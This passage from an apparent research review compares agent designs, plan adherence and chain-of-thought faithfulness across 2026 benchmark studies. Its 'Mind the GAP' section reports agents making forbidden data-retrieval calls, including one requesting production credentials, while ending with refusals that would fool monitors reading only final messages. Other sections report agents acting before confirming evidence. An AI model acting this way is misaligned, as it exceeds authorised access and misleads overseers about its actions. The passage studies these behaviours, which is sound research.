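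The consistency score can be misleading because it can fall when a model improves. An agent that always fails a task scores a perfect 1 for it, while one that solves it in four runs out of five scores 0.36. This may partly explain why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models have more ways of solving a task. The predictability score, which is part of the combined score, should rise with accuracy even if nothing else changes. A perfectly calibrated agent scores 0.75 if it is right half the time and about 0.95 if it is right 95% of the time.

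The tests were also small, and the settings differed between models. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. An agent will fail a task with a wrong answer key every time, so faulty tasks can make failure look consistent. Models ran at a sampling temperature of zero where possible, but reasoning models don't allow this and ran on their default settings. Each benchmark used a single scaffold, so the results describe the models but don't show whether ReAct is more or less reliable than planning first.

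### ReAct and planning agents on the same tasks

Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, compared four designs on all 164 airline and retail tasks in τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench. The first was plain ReAct. The second wrote a plan but did not enforce it, and the third gave the plan to a ReAct executor as an explicit instruction. The fourth also had a verifier check the plan before execution for problems such as missing information or tools that don't exist.

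Besides final success, they measured the share of runs in which every tool call was valid. A call is invalid if, for example, it uses a customer number that the agent hasn't looked up. The agent may correct the mistake and still succeed, but in a live system a rejected call can waste time or money. Each cell gives the final success rate, then the share of runs with only valid calls.

| Design | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
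|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43%, 95% | 46%, 84% | 18%, 52% |
| Plan written, not enforced | 46%, 94% | 51%, 82% | 18%, 55% |
| Plan given as an instruction | 51%, 93% | 49%, 79% | 18%, 60% |
| Plan checked first | 46%, 93% | 45%, 81% | 14%, 51% |

The best design depends on the model and the measure. With GPT-5.4, giving the plan as an instruction had the highest success rate, while ReAct had the most runs without an invalid call. With GPT-4.1, the unenforced plan succeeded most often. But each agent ran each task only once, and the confidence intervals for the two GPT models' success rates extend about eight points either way, so most of these rankings could change in a second run.

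The differences were much larger on BFCL, a benchmark of function calls whose steps depend less on what a user says along the way. On 200 of its tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 61% with plain ReAct and 94% with the plan as an instruction. However, the agent made only valid calls in just 47% of the runs with the plan. Checking the plan first raised that share to 94% and kept success at 94%. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that plans become outdated when a customer's replies and a changing database affect what the agent should do next. This fits the earlier ADaPT results, in which a fixed plan beat ReAct on crafting recipes but lost to it on shopping.

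In the BFCL results, the planned agent went on to succeed in 88% of cases after an invalid call, while plain ReAct succeeded in none of its 61, although both ran the same kind of loop. This difference is hard to explain. Any reminder a plan might give of what remains to be done seems too weak to cause it.

In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared agent designs on finding the causes of faults in cloud software. They produced 754 faults in two running systems, an online shop and a train-ticket service, and saved what the diagnostic tools would return, so every agent could investigate the same faults while choosing its own queries. They also recorded which facts an investigator would need to confirm each diagnosis.

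All the agents below used the same model, GLM-5.1. Plan-and-Execute has a planner that sets subgoals for a ReAct executor and revises them as evidence comes in. Reflection reviews a proposed diagnosis and can reopen the investigation. Codex and OpenCode are ready-made coding agents.

| Agent | Shop: correct | Shop: full evidence | Shop: tokens | Tickets: correct | Tickets: full evidence | Tickets: tokens |
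|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 81% | 68% | 55,000 | 55% | 38% | 129,000 |
| Plan-and-Execute | 76% | 64% | 60,000 | 62% | 50% | 127,000 |
| Reflection | 84% | 68% | 77,000 | 57% | 36% | 231,000 |
| Codex | 86% | 83% | 126,000 | 67% | 81% | 205,000 |
| OpenCode | 84% | 81% | 106,000 | 63% | 71% | 361,000 |

ReAct scored five points higher than Plan-and-Execute on the shop and seven points lower on the ticket service. In the ticket service, a fault in a shared database can cause errors in many other components, so a planner that keeps track of competing explanations may be more useful there. In a separate test with a lower step limit, the same ReAct agent scored 78% and 53%, so a shift of two or three points needs no special explanation. The two coding agents gathered much more complete evidence than the others on both systems. Their scaffolds kept them investigating longer, which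 seems to have mattered more than whether they planned first.

The agents often diagnosed the fault correctly from incomplete evidence. In the main tests, which used ReAct, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the facts to confirm it in 33% of shop cases and 29% of ticket cases. One investigation correctly blamed a delay in a service's code without opening the code, which contained an explicit three-second pause. Wang and colleagues checked 100 such runs from three models by hand and confirmed that the investigation was incomplete in 95. An agent that guesses well from the first error message will do badly when a different fault produces the same message.

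ReAct also did well with household robots. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026) ran 1,350 simulated episodes of jobs such as fetching water and putting away groceries, all with GPT-5.6 Luna. They varied what the robot remembered about the house and whether objects were hidden, missing or replaced. ReAct completed 45% of the episodes. VLM-TAMP, in which the model sets subgoals and a symbolic planner works out the actions, completed 32%. Tru-POMDP, which keeps a weighted set of guesses about where things are and searches for the best action, completed 33%. Neither alternative closely resembles Plan-and-Act, and the researchers had to adapt all three systems to their simulator.

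In the logs, VLM-TAMP and ReAct had different weaknesses. VLM-TAMP sometimes stopped after carrying out its list of actions, even though the job was unfinished, and it left an object unplaced in 35% of episodes, compared with 13% for ReAct. ReAct depended more on correct memory. Its score for combined progress and efficiency fell from 0.71 with accurate memory to 0.52 with outdated memory, while VLM-TAMP scored slightly higher with outdated memory. When an object wasn't in the house, ReAct sometimes kept returning to places it had already searched.

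### Checking before acting

If errors spread from step to step, checking a conclusion before the agent acts on it should help. Yuan and colleagues, who define faithfulness as support from the available evidence, built a method called SAVeR to do this. The model writes four candidate lines of reasoning, each starting from a different approach, and the software picks two that differ in structure. An audit then checks these for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, circular arguments and contradictions. The model rewrites only the faulty steps, and the audit repeats for up to ten rounds before the agent commits to a conclusion.

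On HotpotQA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SAVeR cut the share of unsupported steps to 9%, from 27% with ordinary chain of thought and 24% with a debate between several copies of the model. Exact-match accuracy rose to 43.7%, from 38.3% with chain of thought and 43.1% with debate. Accuracy was about the same when Yuan and colleagues removed the audit (43.8%) or the repairs (44.0%), so auditing doesn't explain the gain. The gain probably came from writing several candidates, while the audit and repairs made the reasoning better supported. The same auditing procedure also produced the scores for unsupported steps, which favours a method designed to satisfy it. The tests covered only question answering with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and SAVeR needs many more model calls than a single chain of thought.

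In DeReAct, the system that Vohra and colleagues compared with plain ReAct, a critic model reviews each proposed action and can block it before it reaches the environment. After each action, another model rewrites a summary of what the evidence has established, leaving out the agent's own unverified reasoning. The agent can finish only when that summary supports its answer. In the train booking, the agent would need the confirmation number to finish, not just a thought that the 8:15 was booked.

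The table shows average success on a single attempt, with plain ReAct first and DeReAct second. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software bugs to fix. The costs are averages at list prices.

| Agent's model | GAIA | Cost per GAIA run | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9%, 41.4% | $0.02, $3.67 | 37.0%, 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3%, 54.5% | $0.57, $5.08 | 48.9%, 54.1% |
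| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6%, 62.6% | $1.70, $4.85 | 65.9%, 65.6% |

The checks helped the two weaker models and made no clear difference to Opus, although chance could account for Sonnet's gain on GAIA. On SWE-bench, the checks raised the weaker models' average success rate per attempt more than the share of bugs they fixed at least once in three attempts, so much of the benefit was greater consistency on bugs they could already fix.

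With Opus, DeReAct mainly improved the quality of the evidence. A separate model, which did not see whether the answers were correct, judged that 69% of DeReAct's GAIA runs had complete evidence and met all the task's constraints, compared with 60% for ReAct. The agent admitted guessing in 15% of DeReAct's runs, compared with 21% of ReAct's. Some of ReAct's correct answers were lucky guesses, so a stricter agent can have better evidence for its answers without scoring higher.

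A weak checker can lower an agent's success rate. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 decided whether Opus had finished, it rejected 96% of the final answers in one configuration, and success on GAIA fell by five points. In a separate test on τ³-bench, Rezaeian and colleagues also found that their most thorough plan checker added about 41,000 tokens and three minutes per task without changing the success rate.

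A few very long runs, some of which reached the 1,000-step limit, raise the averages in the cost column. A typical run cost much less, with a median of $0.64 for Opus with DeReAct and $0.21 without. Even so, on GAIA, using a stronger model gave better accuracy for less money than adding a checker to a weaker one. Sonnet in a plain ReAct loop was more accurate than Qwen with DeReAct and cost less than a sixth as much on average, and plain Opus beat Sonnet with DeReAct at about a third of the cost.

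## Comparing what agents say they will do with what they do

Rezaeian and colleagues gave a ReAct executor its plan as an instruction and counted successes and invalid tool calls, but neither count shows whether the executor followed the plan. Other researchers have compared agents' plans and stated decisions with their recorded actions. How well they match depends largely on how soon the action comes after the statement. Agents nearly always carry out a decision they have just written, but they often skip or reorder the steps of a long plan.

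### Plans supplied by the developer

Many coding agents receive a plan in their standing instructions. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for fixing bugs in real software projects. SWE-agent's default plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch with further tests. The scaffold does not enforce this plan. The agents ran on GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, all released in 2025 or earlier.

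Software assigned each action to a phase, and its labels matched those of two human annotators almost perfectly. If $\Phi$ is the set of $m$ phases in the plan and $L$ is the set of phases that appear in the run, the three scores are

$$PPC=\frac{|\Phi\cap L|}{|\Phi|},\qquad POC=\frac{\mathrm{LIS}(i_1,\dots,i_m)}{m},\qquad PPF=\frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi\cup L|}$$

Phase compliance (PPC) is the share of planned phases the agent carried out at least once. For order compliance (POC), $i_k$ is the step at which planned phase $k$ first occurs. LIS stands for the longest increasing subsequence, and its length is the largest number of phases that occurred in the planned order. Phase fidelity (PPF) drops when the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan, such as running the project's existing tests. Despite its name, it doesn't measure faithfulness. The overall score is the cube root of the product of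 the three scores.

In one failed run, the agent started writing tests for the bug before it had read the code. Navigation, reproduction, patching and validation first occurred at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence has three steps (1, 8, 10), so the order score is 3/4. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, its overall score is still 0.91. In another failed run, the agent read the code, patched it and stopped. Its phase score is 2/4, and its order score is also 2/4 even though the two phases came in the right order, because the formula divides by the number of planned phases. Skipping a phase therefore lowers the overall score more than doing it at the wrong time.

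Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely in runs that fixed the bug. For DeepSeek-V3, the difference was too small to be meaningful. GPT-5 mini tended to follow the plan more closely in runs that failed, probably because it skipped reproducing easy bugs and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. Close compliance can therefore reflect a difficult bug, so we can't tell from these comparisons what the plan itself contributes.

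Changing the plan is a better test. When Liu and colleagues removed it, all four models fixed fewer bugs. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which kept following much of the same workflow without instructions. It was much larger for DeepSeek-R1, even though that model had followed the plan least closely, so a plan can apparently help an agent that doesn't follow it closely.

Each model also fixed between 11 and 34 bugs without the plan but not with it. When the researchers repeated the runs to allow for chance, this held for between 4 and 16 of those bugs per model. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the agent to write a test for the bug, but the test was wrong and the agent kept revising its patch to pass it.

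Overall, agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. GPT-5 mini, for example, did much worse when the plan left out validation, because it submitted faulty patches without checking them. The DeepSeek-R1 results are harder to interpret because the model often wrote malformed tool calls, which have more to do with output format than with the quality of the plan. It did so on 349 of the 497 bugs when the plan left out reproduction, and on 413 when the plan had a harmless extra step at the end, summarizing the changes.

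Another version of the plan put patching before reproduction. Devstral-small mostly kept to the usual order. In its successful runs it carried out 99% of the planned phases but had an order score of 0.75, which is exactly what an agent gets if it doesn't change the order at all. Its high compliance with the standard plan may therefore have been habit, with the instructions making little difference.

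Liu and colleagues also tried reinserting the standard plan into the context every five steps. All four models then fixed more bugs, but compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3. For the other three, the benefit must have come from something the compliance score doesn't measure, such as less time spent exploring irrelevant directories. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs, compliance was 13% lower on average, though that comparison used only 31 bugs. The researchers conclude that strict compliance is neither necessary nor always beneficial, and suggest using the score to spot harmful departures from the plan instead of maximising it.

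### Plans that agents write themselves

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent follows a plan more closely if it wrote the plan. Each agent chose a planning mode and wrote a plan to match. A predefined plan stays fixed, a sequential plan can change after each step, a hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals, and a search plan lists competing approaches. A generic ReAct executor then received the plan in its prompt.

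A rule-based check compared the plan with the log. A run passed only if the agent carried out every step that called for an action, in the declared order. The agent could take other actions in between. The table shows the share of runs that passed. Mind2Web is a set of 1,341 tasks on many different websites.

| Model | ALFWorld, all plans | ALFWorld, 4–5 steps | ALFWorld, 6–7 steps | ALFWorld, 8–10 steps | Mind2Web | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
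|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27.4% | 36.7% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 44.6% | 25.4% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 23.7% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 36.1% | 23.5% | 42.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 21.5% | 49.6% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 28.2% | 12.1% | 61.4% |

Some decline with length is expected, because one missed step fails the whole run. Gemma's agent kept 49.6% of its plans of four or five steps. If it were equally likely to keep each step, independently of the others, that likelihood would be about 86% per step, and it would keep a nine-step plan about 25% of the time. But it never kept a plan of eight to ten steps. The type of plan may be part of the reason, because Gemma's hierarchical plans averaged ten steps and its sequential plans only about four.

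The check also counts some sensible adaptation as failure. DeepSeek's agent chose a sequential plan for at least 107 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks in every round of testing, and a sequential plan by definition lets the agent change the remaining steps. An agent that finds the mug sooner than expected and drops a search step is doing what it declared, but it fails the check. Search plans cause a similar problem. In one, the agent listed the fridge and a countertop as places to get a tomato. It opened the fridge, then took the tomato from the countertop, so it couldn't carry out both approaches in full. Oota and colleagues warn that this makes the search results not comparable with the others.

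People also find the judgement difficult. Two annotators read 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71 of them. Their agreement corrected for chance was 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The software agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.31 and 0.34). The percentages in the table are therefore rough, and they depend on how much freedom a plan is supposed to leave the agent. Agents could also fail the check and still complete the task. DeepSeek's agent succeeded in 48% of the ALFWorld tasks but kept to its plan in only 27%, so it succeeded after departing from the plan in at least about a fifth of its runs.

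Next, Oota and colleagues replaced the generic executor with four specialised ones, each programmed to enforce one planning mode. They report that this raised success on ALFWorld from 0.48 to 0.92. The table gives the DeepSeek results behind that claim.

| Arrangement | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| ReAct, no plan | 44.0% |
| ReAct, plan in the prompt | 48.0% |
| ReAct three times, a judge model picks one run | 52.6% |
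| ReAct three times, any success counts | 60.0% |
| Executor for the mode that the agent declared | 72.1% |
| Hierarchical executor on every task | 84.0% |
| Search executor on every task | 91.8% |

The 0.92 success rate comes from using the search executor on every task, whatever mode the agent had declared. When the declared mode determined the executor, the success rate was 0.72. The agents were also poor at choosing a mode, since shuffling their choices among the tasks would have given about the same success rates.

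Extra attempts explain part of the search result. The search executor tried an average of 3.3 plans per ALFWorld task, each in a fresh copy of the game, and a judge model picked the most promising run. Giving plain ReAct three attempts and the same judge raised its success by about 9 points, compared with a 48-point gain for search. Even a perfect judge would have brought ReAct only to 60%. On SWE-bench Verified, ReAct with three attempts did slightly better than search (41.0% against 40.0%), so search's advantage depends on the task.

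The hierarchical executor's 84% success rate is harder to attribute to extra attempts, because it doesn't run competing plans. But it makes many more model calls than ReAct, and dividing the work may help more than keeping the steps in order. It completed its whole plan in only 37% of the ALFWorld tasks. The sequential executor, which revises its plan as it goes, completed every plan but succeeded in 63% of the tasks.

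An agent can also complete its plan while its planner and executor disagree about the state of the task. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares what the two assert about that state. The disagreement rate was 26.5% with Claude Opus 5 in both roles and 41.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Among runs in which the executor completed every subgoal, 82.9% contained at least one disagreement. Misread screenshots seem to cause much of the disagreement, since the rates fell to 9.6% and 2.5% when both roles received the state as text. When the researchers sampled each role repeatedly on the same screenshots, planner and executor disagreed with each other more than either did with itself, so random sampling doesn't explain the rest.

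### A stated decision and the next action

Poker allows a closer comparison because every turn ends in one clear action. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em. Some agents had to write a line naming their decision just before giving the action in a structured format. The stated decision differed from the action in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

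Wang also tried to infer the decision from the rest of the text, using software that searched for phrases such as "best to call" and took the last one. The apparent rate of disagreement rose to 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. The increase came from the extraction method rather than the agents' behavior, since the software can easily pick the wrong option when a player writes that it could call but that raising is stronger. The software also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses. Any study that automatically extracts intentions from prose could overstate inconsistency in the same way.

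The low rates are real but not very demanding. The decision line comes immediately before the action and nothing happens in between, so the agent mostly has to repeat a word. A harder requirement is that the decision should follow from the agent's own reasoning. To test this, Wang had agents write down two estimates, a rule and a decision. The first estimate is the equity $E$, roughly the agent's chance of winning the pot. The second is the pot odds $O$, the cost of calling divided by the size of the pot after the call. If the pot holds 50 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. The rule was:

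- fold if $E<O$
- raise if $E>O+0.05$
- otherwise call

In one hand, the agent put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, which made the threshold for raising 0.217. Its equity was almost twice that. The agent restated the rule correctly but decided to call, writing that the hand's "marginal strength" against several opponents did not justify a raise. It then called. This turn passes the consistency test because the action matches the stated decision, even though the decision contradicts the rule the agent had just restated.

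Wang was able to classify 653 of Haiku's errors, which were decisions that differed from a reference action calculated from simulated hands. In 38% of them the agent's estimate of its equity was well off, and another 29% were close calls. The remaining 33% (218 decisions) contradicted the agent's own rule, and in 99.5% of those the agent acted more cautiously than the rule required. Wang argues that trouble with arithmetic would have produced errors in both directions. That argument is weaker than it looks, because raising is the boldest option and an agent that should raise can only err towards caution. The size of the errors is better evidence. The agent's stated equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising, so most of these decisions were not near misses.

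A further test added an instruction to apply the rule mechanically, without remarks about the quality of the hand, and to raise even when the hand looked weak. The share of decisions that broke the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%, and nearly all of the remaining violations were still cautious. This fits the explanation that hedging overrides the rule, but the explicit instruction to raise could also have produced more raises without any change in the hedging. DeepSeek-Reasoner broke its stated rule in 3.1% of its decisions, compared with 11.3% for Haiku. The DeepSeek model's errors came mainly from poor estimates and close calls.

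### Refusing a request after making the call

Disagreement between words and actions matters more when the action is forbidden. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools for work in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and tried to get the agents to retrieve data without authorization. A run counted as a gap if the agent made a forbidden tool call but, in its final message, refused the request and revealed no private data.

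All six models at least occasionally made a forbidden call in a run that ended in a refusal. This happened in 219 of about 4,500 runs (5%) even when the instructions stressed privacy and authorisation. Among runs that ended in a refusal, the share with a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under those instructions to 79.3% for GPT-5.2 under instructions that encouraged tool use.

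Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final message, which came after the tool calls, so these figures do not mean that agents announced a refusal and then broke it. An agent may have queried the records, realised that they were private and declined to pass them on. The researchers acknowledge this but count the query as the violation, since in a live system the request reaches the database whatever the agent writes afterwards. Their tools also returned all the data they held, and in four of the six fields any call to a data tool was forbidden, so an agent could not make a harmless query first to see what the data contained. Either way, a company that monitored only final messages would have missed the call.

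An agent's full reasoning could be a better guide to its actions than its stated refusal. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that the user was trying to manipulate it and wrote that it should not help bypass security measures. It then reasoned that the tools' own access controls would settle whether the user had permission, and requested four sets of production credentials. Software blocked the requests. The plan to make them appeared in the second half of the reasoning, so someone who read only the first half would have expected no requests.

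### Acting before the evidence is in

An agent can also do what it said it would, and even get the right result, without checking the facts that would justify the action. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, give the example of a customer who wants a refund for a duplicate charge. Before paying, the agent should confirm that the charge is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and that the amount is right. Looking up a different charge for the same amount doesn't count. Their software records which facts the agent has observed about each item and compares that record with what each action requires.

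The tests covered ten combinations of model and scaffold, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In tasks that called for a single action, agents tried to act before they had all the required evidence in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs in which they made an attempt. When they had all the evidence first, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93% of the time. The weak point was the investigation, much as in Cloud-OpsBench, where agents often named the right fault without confirming it.

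The same agents could usually recognise a justified action. Given all the evidence and a proposed action for 100 of these tasks, three combinations judged the action correctly 95% to 99% of the time, although every proposed action was valid, so an agent that approved everything would have scored 100%. They completed only 28% to 52% of the tasks when they had to gather the evidence and act for themselves. A second test mixed valid and invalid actions, and supplied the proposed action both when agents were given the evidence and when they had to find it. The gap shrank to between 5 and 13 points for most combinations with complete results, and one combination did better when it had to investigate. Judging a proposed action therefore seems to be a small part of the difficulty, compared with finding the evidence and constructing the action.

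Other researchers have found similar gaps between a correct judgement and the action that should follow. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares whether a model recognises that a task needs a tool with whether it calls one. On tasks that all required a tool, a large Qwen3 model without reasoning more often recognised the need but failed to call a tool than called one without recognising the need. The difference was 42.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the reasoning version of that model. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes some failures in simple grid worlds to how agents turn available information into action, not to missing information.

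Lin and colleagues also removed a decisive record from 43 tasks. Three agents acted less often, but they still acted in about half of these runs. When the person making the request claimed that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, the agents acted in only 6 to 10 of the 43 tasks. The researchers point out that a log of the information an agent had when it acted doesn't show which information the model relied on.

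### Reconciling the results

Agents can act on their latest decision almost every time and still fail to follow a long plan. At poker, DeepSeek-Reasoner's actions contradicted the decision just before them 1.4% of the time. If agents departed from their plans only in this way and at this rate, they would follow a nine-step plan in 88% of runs. On ALFWorld, no model followed more than about 1% of its plans of eight to ten steps. The games and models differ, and the ALFWorld check is strict, but the gap is far too large for such contradictions to explain.

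The more likely explanation is that the agent's decisions drift. With each new thought and observation, the plan falls further back in the executor's context. Every action can match the thought before it even as the thoughts move away from the plan, as when the booking agent fails to check the railcard. A developer can therefore rely on an explicit statement of the next action, but a plan is a poor guide to what the agent will do at the tenth step, so the scaffold has to enforce the order of steps when it matters.

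Neither kind of match measures faithfulness. The booking agent that follows list order is perfectly consistent, even though it gives a false reason. An agent can also be inconsistent but give its real reason. The poker agent broke its own rule, but it also wrote that its hand was marginal. If that impression made it call, the trace was faithful even though the rule did not support the call. Similarly, an agent that drops its plan and writes down the real reason has poor adherence but a faithful trace.

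## Experiments that edit the reasoning before the agent acts

In the train booking, the agent writes that it will take the 8:15 and then calls the booking tool. Suppose a researcher pauses the run before the call, changes "8:15" to "8:45" in the thought and lets the agent continue. If the thought drives the action, the agent should book the 8:45. If it still books the 8:15, the choice must have come from somewhere else, such as the search results. If it books the 7:03 or nothing at all, the action depends on the thought's wording but not on its meaning, so researchers have to check whether the action matches the edit, not only whether it changed.

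Most of these experiments used open-weight models or older hosted ones, because developers cannot edit the reasoning of current hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Truncation, mistakes and paraphrase

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) described four edits that researchers still use. They tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. First, they cut each chain of thought short after every sentence and asked for the answer. Second, they had another model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there. Third, they reworded the reasoning to test whether the choice of words carried hidden information. Fourth, they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether the model only needed more text to compute with.

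One question asked what share of a population has at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model's own reasoning gave the right answer, 7.2%. After an edit changed 24% to 20% in that reasoning, the model calculated 6%, did not find it among the options and picked 4.67%, so its answer fell, as the false number implied.

The table covers five of the eight sets. The middle columns show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over every point where the researchers cut or altered the reasoning.

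| Questions | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68%, 71% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71%, 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

On the logic questions, the reasoning often affected the answer but barely improved accuracy, and on HellaSwag it reduced accuracy. Reasoning can therefore influence an answer without being useful. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, and replacing it with dots brought no gain, so neither information hidden in the wording nor extra computation alone explained the benefit of reasoning in this model.

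On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models give less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. But they acknowledge that written steps can be faithful even when a model doesn't need them. They also could not independently observe the model's real process.

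### Errors that the agent can correct

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, applied the same idea to an agent built on GPT-4o. The causal model behind the test treats each reasoning step $s_i$ as a product of the question $q$, the earlier steps, the model's weights $\theta$ and some random noise $\epsilon_i$. The answer $a$ depends on the question and all the steps:

$$s_i=f_i(q,s_{<i};\theta)+\epsilon_i,\qquad a=f_a(q,s_1,\dots,s_n;\theta)$$

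The test replaces one step with a contradictory one. The agent then writes the remaining steps afresh and gives a new answer, $a^*$. If $S$ is the similarity of the two answers, from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\phi=1-S(a,a^*)$$

A run counts as a violation if the answer stays nearly the same despite a strong edit. Khanzadeh calls this causal decoupling. The framework allows four edits: flipping the logic of a step, reversing a fact, negating a premise, and swapping cause and effect. The experiments used only the logic flip, and only on the first step.

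| Questions | Average score $\phi$ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one run, the first step was edited into a denial that humans cause climate change, and the final answer was almost identical to the original answer. Khanzadeh takes such results as proof that the reasoning is "Reasoning Theater" and that the decision comes from stored knowledge.

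The results do not support a claim that strong. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often notices the contradiction in its next steps and goes back to the usual answer. In those runs, the answer follows from the corrected reasoning, and the correction is visible in the full trace. The booking agent would do the same if someone edited its first thought to say that the 9:45 arrives before noon and it then rechecked the search results. Decoupling would require the answer to stay the same while all the later steps still built on the false premise, and the violation count doesn't distinguish such runs from those in which the agent corrected itself.

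The sample size is also unclear, because the paper describes 500 queries in one place and 30 traces in another. The violation rates can't all come from 30 traces, since a rate that rounds to 92% needs at least 12 traces and one that rounds to 96% needs at least 23, which together exceed 30. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that GPT-4o's answers to familiar factual questions usually stay the same when the first reasoning step is made false, while its answers to mathematical questions usually change. This matches the earlier pattern, in which reasoning mattered most where the model could not answer without it. The experiment also tested only answers, not tool calls or other actions.

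### Planted reasons for a bad action

In one test on agents, the model had no chance to correct the text. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, trained Qwen3-8B to compare actions. At each step of a task, the model saw an expert's action and an alternative that the untrained model had proposed, in random order. It earned its main reward for picking the expert's action, whatever reasoning it wrote.

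The researchers then had the model choose between actions in 400 new pairs from ALFWorld, under three conditions. In the first, the model reasoned freely, and in the second, it had to choose without reasoning. In the third, they inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action as if the model had written it, ended the reasoning there and asked only for the choice.

| Result on 400 choices | Original model | Trained model |
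|---|---|---|
| Correct with its own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Correct without reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Correct after a planted wrong argument | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Followed the planted argument | 81.75% | 28.25% |

The original model did no better with its own reasoning than without it, yet it followed someone else's bad argument 81.75% of the time. So an agent may get no benefit from the reasoning it writes, even when editing its reasoning easily changes its actions.

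The trained model's results are harder to interpret. Training made its reasoning less faithful if judged only by whether its actions follow the text, because it now often acts against the planted argument. But it picked the right action 80.75% of the time with no reasoning, so it had good grounds for rejecting a wrong argument. Its own reasoning still added 5.75 points, or 23 of the 400 choices. After a planted argument, the trained model gave neither of the two actions in 21% of cases, compared with 16% for the original model, so some of its resistance may have been confusion.

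A better edit would give the agent no good reason to ignore it. Changing "8:15" to "8:45" comes close, because both trains cost £38 and arrive before noon. An agent that repeatedly ignored this edit would be stronger evidence that the thought didn't determine its booking. If the edit named the 9:45, which arrives too late, the agent might ignore it because it had checked the deadline.

### Separating content from format

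An edit also changes the form of the text, and that alone can alter the action. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and must decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Qwen3-8B spoke at 98.9% of the points where it should have stayed silent when it wrote no reasoning, and at 23.2% when it did. Any edit that disrupts the reasoning could therefore make the model more likely to speak, whatever the deleted sentences contained.

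Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of the decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is the effect of keeping the first half's content, and it is too large to attribute to chance. The 27.7% figure alone doesn't show that the model depended heavily on the missing half.

Mendi and Bent call this effect modest. The full trace may have more influence, because the comparison measures only the first half's contribution. In the algebra questions Lanham and colleagues used, truncated reasoning seldom led to the original answer until the last two steps.

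The missing control also spoiled an attempt to train for faithfulness. Mendi and Bent gave the model a reward of

$$r=\mathbb{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1+0.3\,d)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is 1 if finishing the reasoning led to a different decision from cutting it short. A model could earn this bonus by becoming sensitive to whether a complete block of reasoning was present, without relying more on its content. In three training runs with the bonus, the gap between truncation and filler was between 6.3 and 11.0 points. In three runs without it, the gap ranged from -7.0 to 11.0. The untrained model's gap, at 12.6 points, was larger than any of them.

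*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) controls for format without using filler. It compares an edit that reverses a fact in an agent's reasoning, such as whether a file is locked, with one that changes only the letter case of the text. Changing the case had almost no effect, so the disruption from editing can't explain the effect of reversing the fact.

### Robots whose actions ignore the edit

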